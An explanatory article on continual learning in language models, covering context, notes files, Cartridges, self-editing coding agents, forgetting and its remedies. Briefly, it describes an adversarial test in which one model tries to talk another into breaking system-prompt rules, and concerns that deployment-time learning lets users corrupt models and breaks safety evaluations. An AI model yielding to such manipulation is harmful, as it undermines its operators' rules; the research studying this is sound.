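# Continual learning in AI systems: its effect on training data and capability growth

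## What continual learning is and why released models lack it

In artificial intelligence, continual learning means that a system makes lasting improvements from what it encounters after release, without losing the abilities it already had. People learn this way. A new employee makes mistakes, hears about them, and makes fewer after a few months. Most language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do not learn this way. Their developers train and release them, and each model then stays the same until a newer version replaces it. Machine-learning researchers have worked on the problem for decades, mostly with small networks. It reached a much larger audience in 2025 through an essay on why chatbots make poor employees.

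### From pretraining to release

A language model is a neural network that uses a very large collection of numbers, called weights, to predict the text that follows the text it receives. The weights start out random, and training changes them a little at a time. Whatever the model learns during training is stored in these weights.

CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (September 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose the data or techniques behind their models, so an open model makes a better example. A good one is Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced in *Olmo 3* (November 2025). In a lecture on how Ai2 builds its models, Heineman (2026) calls a release "fully open" if it includes the weights, copies of the model saved partway through training, all the data, the code and the detailed recipes.

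Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. Olmo 3's collection holds six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web pages, scientific papers and code, by the count in The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model*. The model reads a passage and at every point assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, write the quantity that training drives down, the loss, as

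L = −(1/T) Σₜ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, and P is the probability the model gave to wₜ, the token that came next. If that probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the term for that token falls from about 2.3 to 0.7. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss on that batch, then moves it slightly in that direction.

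Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* describes how Ai2 built its base model in three stages: general pretraining, "midtraining" on targeted data, and training to handle longer text. A base model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so Ai2 then post-trained it. This began with instructions paired with good responses (supervised fine-tuning), followed by pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation). The last step was reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, a scorer grades them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

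Every stage of training updates the same weights, though the data and the objective change between stages. The updates stop when the model is released. Ai2 announced Olmo 3.1 on 12 December 2025, about three weeks after Olmo 3, but copies of Olmo 3 that people had already downloaded did not change.

Commercial models follow the same order, which Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A company may collect its users' feedback and train on it, but the result is a new version, which arrives all at once and can be worse at something the old one did well. GPT-6.2 Astra was the latest frontier model in early December 2026. In *AI #197*, the blogger Zvi judged it more intelligent than its predecessors but in many ways less useful, and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5.

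Developers freeze released models partly for technical reasons. Training on new material tends to damage old abilities (called catastrophic forgetting when severe), and repeating the whole of pretraining on updated data costs too much to do often, as Chen and colleagues point out. There would be reasons to freeze models even if continual learning worked perfectly. When a safety institute tests a frozen model, it tests the same model that the public will use, so its findings hold until the next version. Oxford AIGI worries that continual learning would remove this assurance. A model that adjusted itself to every user's reactions would also be easy to corrupt. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, malicious users could soon make it racist, and well-meaning ones could gradually weaken its original training.

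### What is left of a correction

Suppose a company's press officer asks an assistant on Monday to draft an announcement. The draft uses "clients", but the house style is "customers". She points this out, and the assistant writes "customers" for the rest of the session.

The model does so because her correction is now in its context window, the text it can process at once. It computes every new word from that text, and the correction makes "customers" more likely than "clients". Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the model's weights, so a colleague who opens a separate session on Monday afternoon still gets "clients".

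On Tuesday the press officer starts a new session. The window is empty and the weights haven't changed since Monday morning, so the assistant writes "clients" again unless the product has an external memory. An external memory is a file or database outside the model that the assistant or the software around it can write to. If a line such as "say customers, never clients" was saved there on Monday, the software can copy it into Tuesday's window, and the assistant uses the right word from the start.

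The note gives the model only the information written in it. If the press officer also cut two adverbs, moved the chief executive's quotation to the end and shortened the headline, a human assistant might have learned from these edits what sort of announcement she likes, but the file has only one line about a noun. Transformer compares the arrangement to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025), a Google Research post, uses the medical term anterograde amnesia, because the model has only what it retained from training and what is in its current context.

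For the correction to reach the weights, the developer would have to collect Monday's conversation and train on it, and the next version would then go to everybody, including firms whose house style is "clients". Some providers let a company train a small add-on to the weights for its own use, but somebody has to set that up as a project, and correcting a word in a conversation doesn't start one.

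*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) also argues that existing models have no effective way to transfer what they learn in context to their long-term weights. It proposes a scheduled offline phase in which the model makes this transfer. The method was still research in late 2026. Google's 27 October post about it gave no plans for deployment, and the experiments used open models with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, as Search Engine Journal pointed out in *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*.

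### A working definition

The 2026 LessWrong series *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* calls an agent a continual learner if it "undergoes persistent updates during deployment", a definition that fits all of these cases. (An LLM agent is a large language model together with the software that lets it carry out tasks.) An agent more or less either meets this definition or doesn't, but how well it learns depends on how constantly it updates, how efficiently the updates add useful knowledge and abilities, and how well it keeps the abilities it had.

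The series counts updates to the weights, the context window, memory banks, the agent's tools and its scaffold (the program that calls the model and supplies its inputs) as continual learning. By this definition, the assistant with a notes file is already a weak continual learner, and the series treats the instruction files of today's coding agents as an early form. Oxford AIGI reserves the term for changes to the weights. The disagreement causes little confusion if writers specify whether they mean the model or the product. A released model does not learn on its own, though the product around it may learn in a limited way. This product-level learning is growing. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a 2026 paper, describes released AI systems as becoming less fixed through memory features, external stores and the first mechanisms for updating parameters after release.

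Persistence is a matter of degree. The correction about "customers" lasts for an hour in the window and perhaps for years in the file, but a window that lasted three months would be persistent enough for a three-month job. Changing the weights doesn't guarantee persistence either. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion weights edited some of them after it received graded answers to practice math problems. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But every session began again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

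Usefulness needs stating because an agent could store every word of every session, and so update constantly, while getting no better at its work.

Lack of forgetting has the longest history of these components. In the traditional set-up, which Chen and colleagues lay out, a learner meets a sequence of tasks, each with its own data, and must end with weights θ that keep the total loss over all of them small:

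min over θ of Σₜ E[ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

In this formula f_θ(x) is the model's answer to an input x from task t, y is the correct answer, and E is the average over that task's data. The learner trains on the tasks one after another, so weights that suit task 5 may perform badly on task 2. In *To Retain or to Adapt?*, Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues (2026) object to an assumption behind much of this work, that a lifelong learner should come as close as possible to the result of training on every task jointly. In the house style example, if the company switches to "clients" next spring, an assistant that still writes "customers" has failed. A continual learner therefore needs to keep only the abilities that are still useful. A talk published by AI Engineer (2026) likewise calls retention insufficient for a system that must revise its beliefs on new evidence.

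### Patel's complaint

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the subject prominent with an essay published in June 2025 (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). By his own estimate, he had spent more than a hundred hours working on small language-model tools for his production work, such as tidying transcripts, picking clips and co-writing essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, which he thought impressive, but it bothered him that they did not improve with use. A user can keep rewriting the instructions, but feedback does not improve a model nearly as much as it improves an employee. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked.

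Patel asked readers to imagine a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who then has to play Charlie Parker from those instructions alone. He thought users could teach a model only through written instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compresses long sessions into a summary, but Patel found that it would often undo an optimisation they had worked out together because the summary omitted the reason for it.

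This evidence is one person's experience with the models of spring 2025, in work where quality is largely a matter of taste. He took no measurements, and models have improved a great deal since. His structural point does not depend on his experience, however, because feedback to an ordinary chatbot still does not change its weights. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him on the podcast, as Transformer reports. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disagreed, and expected further scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning anyway.

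Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the more useful reply in a comment on the essay. He guessed that people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is fairly similar to reinforcement learning. He thought models at the time did this worse because they could not reliably tell whether they had done well and learned less from each update. He saw both as differences of degree that were shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle in most work. In software engineering, models still fell short of a person given three hours, which he attributed to poor agency and confusion.

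### Sample efficiency and generalisation

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves per example or attempt. Generalisation is how well what it learned carries over to cases it has not met, and transfer is when practice on one kind of task improves performance on another kind. Discussions of continual learning tend to conflate these three properties, which the yes-or-no criterion does not cover.

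An assistant whose developer updates its weights every hour from users' corrections is clearly a continual learner. It might still need four hundred corrections before it stops writing "clients", where a new employee needs one. After it learns to avoid the word in press releases, it might still use it in the annual report. More frequent updates would not fix either problem.

A frozen model can learn from a few examples within a session but retain nothing afterward. In Patel's co-writing sessions, the model's suggestions were bad for about the first four paragraphs. After he rewrote a paragraph and showed the model his version, its next suggestions could be good. That is respectable sample efficiency, but the model lost the improvement when the session ended. A company's announcement that its model now updates every night therefore leaves open how many examples the model needs and what else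 improves as it learns.

Three larger questions depend on distinguishing these properties. The first is whether a model that cannot keep learning must be trained on very broad data, because whatever it will need later has to be in the weights beforehand or fit in the context window. A model that updated every hour but learned slowly and narrowly might need broad training just as much. The second is why automated research may begin in coding and mathematics, where a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. The third is how much faster AI capabilities would grow if systems kept learning after release. Patel predicts a sudden jump in the value of models, because copies working in every kind of job could combine what each had learned. Greenblatt replied that the change might be less rapid if learning from few examples took a great deal of computation.

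## Learning through context, notes and tools

Developers can change how a model behaves without changing its weights by changing the text it receives, the files that text comes from or the program that runs the model. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context. Part of the appeal is that mistakes are easy to undo. Oxford AIGI points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a memory store, but nobody knows a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights. How much a system can learn through context is in dispute.

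### Examples in the context window

Suppose the press officer pastes three old drafts into the window, each followed by her edited version, and asks for a fourth announcement. The new draft will probably look more like her edited versions than like the assistant's usual work, because of a mechanism called attention. The model turns each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and passes it up through a stack of layers. At each layer, fixed weights turn that vector into three others: a query q, a key k and a value v. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, write the result for token i as

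y[i] = Σⱼ exp(q[i]·k[j]/√d) v[j] / Σⱼ exp(q[i]·k[j]/√d)

where j runs over every token up to i, and d is the length of the vectors. This is a weighted average of the values, with the most weight on tokens whose keys best match the query. When the assistant reaches the headline, the keys from her three edited headlines should match well, so their values influence the next word.

The software keeps the keys and values in memory while the session lasts, in what engineers call the KV cache. Nothing has to search for the right example, since attention compares the query with every key at every step. But the cache is expensive. Eyuboglu and colleagues calculate that Llama 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, needs 84 gigabytes to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. The model can also pick up the wrong pattern. If all three examples announced new products, some of their cheerfulness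 may turn up in a notice about redundancies. And the cache normally goes when the session ends. (How training gives a model this ability is a question for a later section.)

### Notes, skill files and retrieval

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a LessWrong post, describes the external memory that its author uses for software projects. Every new copy of Claude starts with a short instruction file, which points to much longer documentation that Claude can search when needed. After finishing a task, Claude can add a line to the instruction file (for example, that the company prefers German) and write a full account of what it did and learned in the documentation. Skill files are similar, but each holds instructions for one type of task, and Claude opens the file when it has such a task.

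The short notes are always in the model's context, but each one takes up space there in every session. Documentation takes up space only once the model opens it, and the model will open it only if something suggests that the answer is there.

Once there are thousands of records, software has to choose which to show the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program compares the current task with the records and copies the closest matches into the context window. The records can be documents or the agent's own past attempts, with notes on how they turned out. A commenter on the post describes another approach, Recursive Language Models, which stores a long input as a variable in a Python program. The model searches the variable with code and can call itself on pieces of it. According to the commenter, this gave much better results on long inputs. With GPT-5 the median cost hardly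 changed, though runs took several times longer.

An assistant can save the wrong lesson from an edit. If the press officer shortened Monday's headline only to meet a newswire's length limit, an assistant that doesn't know this might save "she likes short headlines" and shorten every headline from then on. It can also fail to find a correct note when it needs it. If it filed "never name a client before legal approves" under contracts, a search for "spring product announcement" may miss it. Some models also give weight to notes that don't matter. *Prosaic Continual Learning* finds that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, treats notes at the start of its context window as important even when they are irrelevant to the question, while Claude ignores them. As notes accumulate, they also leave less room for the task and contradict one another more often.

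The author attributes most of this to the difficulty of writing good notes. A model has to identify what information it has that a fresh copy would lack, and then predict how that copy will respond to a particular wording. People have similar trouble when they write handover documents for colleagues.

### Cartridges

Text is a bulky way to store what a model has read. Eyuboglu and colleagues replace a long document's KV cache with a much smaller one, which they call a Cartridge. They start with the keys and values of the document's first few hundred or few thousand tokens, then adjust them gradually, as in ordinary network training, while keeping the model's own weights frozen. The software then loads the Cartridge in place of the document, and the model answers as though the document were in its context window.

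The obvious way to train a Cartridge is to have the model predict the document's text, word by word. This produced near-perfect memorisation in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model then did badly on questions that asked for anything except recitation. The method that worked, Self-Study, has two steps. First, the model reads a chunk of the document and holds a conversation with itself about it, starting from a general prompt such as a request for a summary or a question. Then the training program adjusts the Cartridge Z to minimise

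Σ D_KL( F(· | c, x) ‖ F_Z(· | x) )

Here F(· | c, x) is the model's next-token probabilities given the chunk c and the conversation so far, x. F_Z(· | x) is the same model's prediction given the Cartridge instead of the chunk, and D_KL measures how far apart the two predictions are. This is distillation, with the model given the chunk as the teacher.

Across the paper's benchmarks, Cartridges matched the quality of reading the full text while using 38.6 times less memory. In one test, Llama 8B had to translate into English from Kalamang, a language with few written resources, using a 484,000-token textbook almost four times as long as its context window. With a Cartridge of the whole book, it scored 11.0 points higher on chrF, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, than after reading only the first 130,000 tokens. It did about as well with the Cartridge as it did after reading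 a 60,000-token version of the book that people had cut by hand to the useful parts.

A Cartridge takes about half an hour to train on eight H100 chips, even for this small model, so training one is worthwhile only if many questions concern the same text. The software still has to load the right one. A model with separate Cartridges for two companies' annual reports could answer questions that needed both. Errors are harder to find in a Cartridge than in a notes file because nobody can proofread a block of numbers. The experiments used finished documents. For continual learning, the document would have to be the agent's own record of its work, and somebody would have to keep retraining the Cartridge as the record grew.

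### Rewriting the program around the model

An agent can also store a lesson as code. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, built an agent called SICA that edits its own program. It started with basic tools for opening files, overwriting them and running commands. The researchers then ran this loop:

1. Test the current version on a set of benchmarks and store the program and its results in an archive.
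2. Take the best version so far and have it read the archive, choose an improvement and write it into the code.
3. Test the new version and repeat.

"Best" meant the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

for each problem, halved if the agent ran out of time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did most of the work, with OpenAI's o3-mini as a helper for harder reasoning. No weights changed.

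SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, rose from 17% to a peak of 53% over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000 in total. SICA had replaced its crude overwriting tool with one that changed only the relevant lines, and in round 9 it wrote a tool that finds where a program defines a given name. The score fell from 47% in round 9 to 27% in round 13, then reached 53% in round 14. With only 50 tasks, chance can move a result by several points, but it can't plausibly explain the whole rise.

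However, Robeyns and colleagues say that their five-minute time limit probably lowered the starting score, and that much of the early gain came from faster file editing. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a paper on a similar system, reports that in April 2025 the best open-source agent the benchmark's organisers had checked scored 53.0% on the full set. People had designed that agent around the same version of Claude. So SICA, on its smaller sample, seems to have roughly matched what human engineers had already achieved, and did so without their help. The result doesn't show that an agent can keep improving beyond that point.

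Code has a large advantage over notes because it runs every time without having to be retrieved, but a bad edit also does damage every time. SICA limited this damage by keeping an archive of its versions, so that after a poor round the next one started from the best version. The archive did not prevent dull ideas. Robeyns and colleagues found that early suggestions strongly influenced later ones, so a run that began with repeated ideas about caching open files tended to produce more of them. The loop gained little on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The main agent often just passed the question to o3-mini, which did better alone than inside the agent.

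SICA also learned before deployment, on benchmarks that came with a scorer. An agent working in an office would need another way to judge its own changes. Researchers have since extended the approach. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists agents that revise their memories, tools, context or code, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an attempt to remove the evaluation step. A later section compares the gains from such methods.

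### Training models to take better notes

*Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training a model to write notes good enough that its weights don't need updating while it is in use. "Prosaic" means that the approach requires no new theory. Developers already use reinforcement learning to reward models for succeeding at a task. Under the proposal, the model would also write notes and documentation after a task, and fresh copies would then attempt further tasks with those notes. The reward would depend on how well all the attempts go, with a penalty for longer notes.

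The choice of further tasks largely determines which notes are rewarded. The author guesses roughly that 89% should be similar to the original task, as one employee's daily tasks are to each other, 10% should be quite different, and 1% should repeat the original. Similar tasks reward notes that carry over, while different ones penalize a copy that applies notes where they don't belong, which is the fault the author sees in Kimi. Longer sequences, in which each copy inherits and edits the previous copy's notes, would reward models for deleting outdated advice.

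By the author's estimate, if half of a million-token window is reserved for the current task, a model that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes for each would fill the other half in 50 days. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last over a year. By then the developer would have released a better model, which would inherit the notes, compress them and carry on. On this view, the model becomes more intelligent only when a new version arrives, but its knowledge of a particular job builds up between releases. A commenter adds that notes published on the open web will eventually reach the weights anyway, because later models will train on them.

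The author calls the training scheme a sketch and had not tested it. It seems a sensible way to address the failures described above, since it rewards a note for how much it helps the next copy. The author warns that models could drift into a dense shorthand that people can't read, which would lose much of the advantage of notes over weights. The proposal also assumes that whatever the model needs to learn can be written down and understood by a copy seeing it for the first time. That is plausible for house style but much less obvious for a new branch of mathematics.

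### Byrnes's argument that understanding must be in the weights

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejected the assumption in March 2026. His thought experiment starts with a language model whose training data contains no linear algebra or anything derived from it. The model then receives linear algebra textbooks in its context window, along with difficult questions that the books do not directly answer. Byrnes predicts that it would fail, however long it had to think.

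Byrnes's reason is that the subject is a web of ideas that explain one another. A sentence about eigenvectors assumes that the reader understands matrix multiplication, which assumes an understanding of matrices. A human student can't follow that sentence on the first day either, but over some weeks her brain changes until she can. The model's weights stay the same however many times it rereads the page. Byrnes accepts that in-context learning can imitate a few steps of real learning, perhaps what a person could manage in a minute, but he doesn't think it can replace years of it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* similarly suggests that changes to the weights could form abstractions that did not exist in the model before, and it favors combining this with the sample efficiency of in-context learning.

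The technical part of the argument is that a model can take only a limited number of steps in sequence. To produce a token, the model makes one forward pass, in which information moves only up through the layers. Attention lets a token look back at earlier tokens, but only at what their lower layers computed. The fourth layer at token 72 cannot use what the seventh layer computed at token 12. Suppose the model needs five layers to make sense of "matrix" from a definition in the window. Later tokens can then use the idea only from the sixth layer upward. If "matrix multiplication" takes five more layers and "eigenvector" another five, the model has used fifteen layers before it starts on the question. These figures are invented, but for any fixed number of layers, a long enough chain of unfamiliar ideas will exceed it. When a concept is in the weights, the model can recognise it almost at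 once.

A commenter on Byrnes's post gave the main reply, which is that a model avoids this limit if it writes out its reasoning. The top layer chooses a token and the bottom layer reads it on the next pass, so the early layers can use conclusions reached in later ones. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can perform about T × L sequential steps. After working on matrices for a while, it could write an explanation in terms it already has concepts for. Its early layers would process that explanation quickly, and the cache would then hold a usable concept of a matrix for every later token. The commenter argued that changing the cache and changing the weights differ little in principle in their effect on the next token.

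The commenter thought current models were bad at this and doubted that pretraining would teach it. Reinforcement learning might teach it by rewarding a model for finding analogies that suit its own early layers, writing several explanations so that it can choose among them in later passes, and noticing when it has failed to understand and looking elsewhere. This would go further than the prosaic proposal, since the notes would have to teach new concepts as well as record facts.

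Byrnes answered that the model's own writing is just more textbook material. The books presumably already explain that a matrix is a linear transformation, so another explanation only makes the textbook slightly longer, and the model must still make sense of it from scratch on the next pass. He compared this to a student sending her notes back in time to herself before the course. Her earlier self would still have weeks of study ahead.

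Written reasoning removes the limit on the total number of steps, and Byrnes doesn't deny it. The two sides still disagree about whether any text, however well chosen, could let a model understand a deep new idea within the few layers available on each pass. The commenter still thought this plausible for models of the near future, but a little less so than before the exchange. The commenter also doubted that automated AI research needs anything as deep as a new linear algebra, because so much useful work remains to be done with concepts that models already have. That second point is probably more important for most jobs. The assistant has to learn the press officer's preferences, for example, but it already knows what headlines and adverbs are.

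### The narrower claim about imitation

Byrnes's post mainly makes a narrower claim, and it is easy to accept one claim and reject the other. He imagined a program that learns the Atari game Breakout from nothing, changing its weights over a million rounds of practice. A transformer (the type of network behind current language models) trains on the full record of that practice by predicting each next move. Its developers then freeze its weights and let it keep playing. Byrnes thinks the transformer could imitate the recorded play but, unlike the original program, would not keep improving beyond it. To keep improving, it would have to do in its temporary activations what the program did through millions of weight changes.

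This claim concerns what imitation can teach a frozen model. A model that learned linear algebra from a textbook would not refute it, because reading a textbook well is much easier than running another learning algorithm for millions of steps. The claim alone also does not rule out that reinforcement learning could teach a model to use its context well. Byrnes doubts that it could, but justifying that doubt requires a further argument.

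### Tests

Byrnes said that nobody had run the linear algebra experiment. In principle, researchers could filter linear algebra out of the training data, train a model from scratch, and compare a copy that has the textbooks in its context window with a copy trained on them. The filtering would be laborious, since matrices appear throughout physics, statistics and computer graphics, and a small model might fail for reasons unrelated to the argument. An easier test would use an invented system of definitions, each building on the last, and measure how long a chain models can handle. If Byrnes is right about serial steps, models with more layers should handle longer chains, and letting a model write explanations to itself should help less than defenders of that approach expect.

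The Kalamang result, the closest test so far, shows that a model can use a very unfamiliar textbook without any change to its weights. But the model already had the concepts of noun, verb and translation, so it was learning new words and rules within a familiar set of ideas. Cartridges don't solve the problem either, at least as Eyuboglu and colleagues train them. In principle, a trained cache could supply the early layers with ideas that normally take many layers to work out. But the teacher in Self-Study is the same model with the text in its context window, so if the model can't make sense of eigenvectors from the text, training on its outputs will add little to the cache.

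The Breakout claim is easier to check. Researchers have trained transformers on records of other programs learning. Byrnes proposed ending the record well before the original program reaches its best play, then testing whether the transformer goes on to beat everything in the record. He had read three papers on this kind of training and found no such result. A commenter offered one of them as a counterexample, but later agreed that its graph was inconclusive. Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a simple method for choosing between slot machines over 50 steps, and reported that the network kept learning through step 100. That is some evidence that imitation can teach a learning rule, though the network was not a transformer. The rule is also very simple, since it uses only each machine's average payout so far and the number of times it has been tried.

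Byrnes's indirect evidence is weaker. He notes that companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models struggle in private codebases full of conventions found nowhere on the internet. Both facts fit his view, but they would also be true if models were merely mediocre at using long contexts and likely to improve. He expects someone will eventually build a system that learns as people do, and that it will contain code that changes the weights.

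## Updating the weights after release, and the forgetting it causes

A developer can resume training on a released model at any time, using the same calculation as in pretraining. But the weights that change to store new information already store what the model learned earlier. If Monday's conversation goes into the training data, the assistant may learn to write "customers" by Tuesday but also become a little worse at French, and nobody may notice until someone uses it for French.

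### Forgetting in a model with two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show the effect. It answers an input x = (x₁, x₂) with

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A has one example, in which the input is (1, 0) and the correct output is 1. Training from w = (0, 0) ends at w = (1, 0), which gives exactly this output.

Task B also has one example, with input (0.8, 0.6) and correct output 0. After learning A, the model outputs 0.8 for this input. Training on B moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, which is opposite to the input vector, until the output reaches 0. The new weights are w = (1, 0) − 0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, −0.48). The model now gets B right, but its output on A has fallen from 1 to 0.36, even though no training example contradicted its original answer to A.

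The model can solve both tasks with the weights (1, −1.33), which give 1 on A and 0 on B. Training on the two examples together reaches these weights. Training on B alone stops at the nearest weights that solve B, because B's example contains no information about A.

The damage depends on how much the two inputs overlap. Both have length 1, and if c is their dot product (0.8 here), A's output after training on B is 1 − c². With c = 0.1 the output would be 0.99, and if the inputs were at right angles, training on B would not change it.

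McCloskey and Cohen described this effect in neural networks in 1989 as catastrophic interference. A network can also lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Andrew Lampinen, in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, describes this as interference that runs forward, because earlier learning impairs later learning. The two-weight model is too simple to show this loss. In a deep network, some units can end up giving zero for every input, and training can't adjust those units. An assistant with this fault might learn the press officer's preferences from a handful of corrections in its first month but need hundreds by its third year.

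According to Lampinen, two common training practices substantially reduce loss of plasticity. Layer normalisation keeps the values inside each layer within a standard range, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step. He adds that some researchers attribute the loss to the experiments, which switch abruptly between tasks, while most real environments change gradually.

### Remedies and their costs

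The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the two-weight model alternates between B and A, its output on A, measured after each lesson on B, rises from 0.36 to 0.59 to 0.74, and reaches 0.99 after ten rounds. The idea owes a lot to theories of human memory in which the hippocampus (a structure deep in the brain) stores an experience quickly, and the cortex then learns it gradually, mixed in with other experiences, so that it doesn't overwrite earlier learning.

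Replay requires keeping the old data. Chen and colleagues rate its storage needs as the highest of the four families of methods they compare, and note that privacy may prevent a developer from keeping raw examples. A company that downloads an open model usually doesn't have the pretraining data. Olmo 3 is an exception, because Ai2 published all of its pretraining data. In 2024, Huang and colleagues tried replacing the old data with training examples that the model generates itself, based on what it can already do.

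Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017, needs no old data while the model learns the new task. It adds a penalty to the loss for moving weights that mattered to the old one:

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the ordinary loss on task B, θ*ᵢ is the value of weight i after training on task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, measures how much a small change in weight i affects the model's predictions on A. In the two-weight model, A's input is (1, 0), so the model's output on A depends only on the first weight, and F = (1, 0). The penalty holds the first weight at 1 and leaves the second free, so training on B alone now reaches (1, −1.33).

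The example makes the method look better than it is, because A uses only one weight. If A's input had been (0.6, 0.8), both weights would matter, and the penalty would discourage changing either one, even though a rise in one and a matching fall in the other would leave A's output the same. The formula scores each weight separately, so it can't account for changes that cancel out. The method also needs an old value and an importance score for every weight, and after many tasks there may be few unimportant weights left to change.

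A developer can instead penalise changes in the model's outputs. During reinforcement learning on language models, the training program often compares the new model's probabilities with the original's and lowers the reward as they diverge. This requires running a second copy of the model, and it slows learning. Suppose the two-weight model receives equal penalties for missing B's target and for departing from its old answer to B. It settles halfway, with an output of 0.4 on B and 0.68 on A, which halves both the forgetting of A and the learning of B. Comparing old and new outputs on A's input would protect A completely, but the developer would need inputs like A's, though not the correct answers.

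Other methods train only a small number of weights. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Removing the adapter restores the old model exactly. While it is loaded, old abilities can still suffer, and a small adapter has less capacity for new material. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) reports both effects.

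Changing fewer weights helps only if they are the right ones. If training on B can change only the second weight, it finds the perfect solution. If it can change only the first, it sets that weight to 0, and the output on A also falls to 0, which is worse than with no restriction. Sparse memory finetuning is meant to select the right weights. It uses a network with special layers that contain a large table of slots, and each token uses only a few of them. The training program updates only the slots that new text activates most, so text that uses other slots should be unaffected. Its developers designed it to cause less forgetting than full training or LoRA. However, the model must already have such layers, and a broad lesson, such as a change of tone, may not fit into a few slots as neatly as a fact does.

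The source of the training examples also affects forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce text that somebody else wrote, some of which it would have been very unlikely to produce. In on-policy reinforcement learning, it practises on its own current attempts, and training makes some of the answers it already gives more likely and others less likely. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) reports that two papers from 2025 found that this protects old abilities. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the protection to updates that change only a small subset of the weights, while *RL's Razor*, by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, attributes it to the limited change in the model's probabilities. However, the model must generate new attempts throughout training, and it learns little from a task on which every attempt fails.

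Self-distillation trains the model's own weights much as Self-Study trains a Cartridge. The developer gives one copy of the assistant the press officer's request and her correction, and gives another copy only the request. The second copy writes a draft, and training moves its probabilities for each word toward the first copy's. This provides a more detailed signal than ordinary reinforcement learning, which may give the whole draft one score. As with a Cartridge, though, training can transfer only what the first copy is able to use from its context window.

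### Forgetting in an adversarial test

Fallah and colleagues measured several of these methods on one task. Their system, CLaaS ("continual learning as a service"), runs behind the interface that software uses to access a chatbot. It saves each conversation in a replay buffer, trains a LoRA adapter on random samples from the buffer, and loads the updated adapter while the model stays in use. They used Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, with one graphics chip for running the model and another for training it.

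The model had to obey a system prompt containing several complicated rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them, and the attacker adapted as the defender improved. Before any learning, these attacks cut the rate of obedience from 54.3% to 27.2%. The model then met 100 scenarios in five batches of 20. After each batch, the researchers tested it on all five, which let them calculate forgetting as

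(1/(K−1)) Σₖ (maxⱼ Mⱼₖ − M_Kₖ)

where K is the number of batches, Mⱼₖ is the success rate on batch k after training on batch j, and the sum leaves out the last batch. For each earlier batch, the formula takes the best score from the point when the model learned it and subtracts the score at the end.

| Method | Success on later batches (%) | Success on all batches at the end (%) | Forgetting (points) |
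|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2 | – |
| Examples in the context window | 28.3 | 24.1 | 8.9 |
| REINFORCE++ (reinforcement learning) | 37.0 | 43.9 | 8.3 |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 37.6 | 49.0 | 5.4 |
| SDPO (self-distillation) | 61.2 | 75.2 | 4.2 |

These are averages over nine runs. Self-distillation learned the most and forgot the least, so here a developer did not have to accept more forgetting to get more learning. The version that learned through its context window forgot the most, even though its weights never changed, and it finished slightly below the model that had learned nothing. So an agent with frozen weights can also forget, if later examples in its window lead it to handle earlier cases worse.

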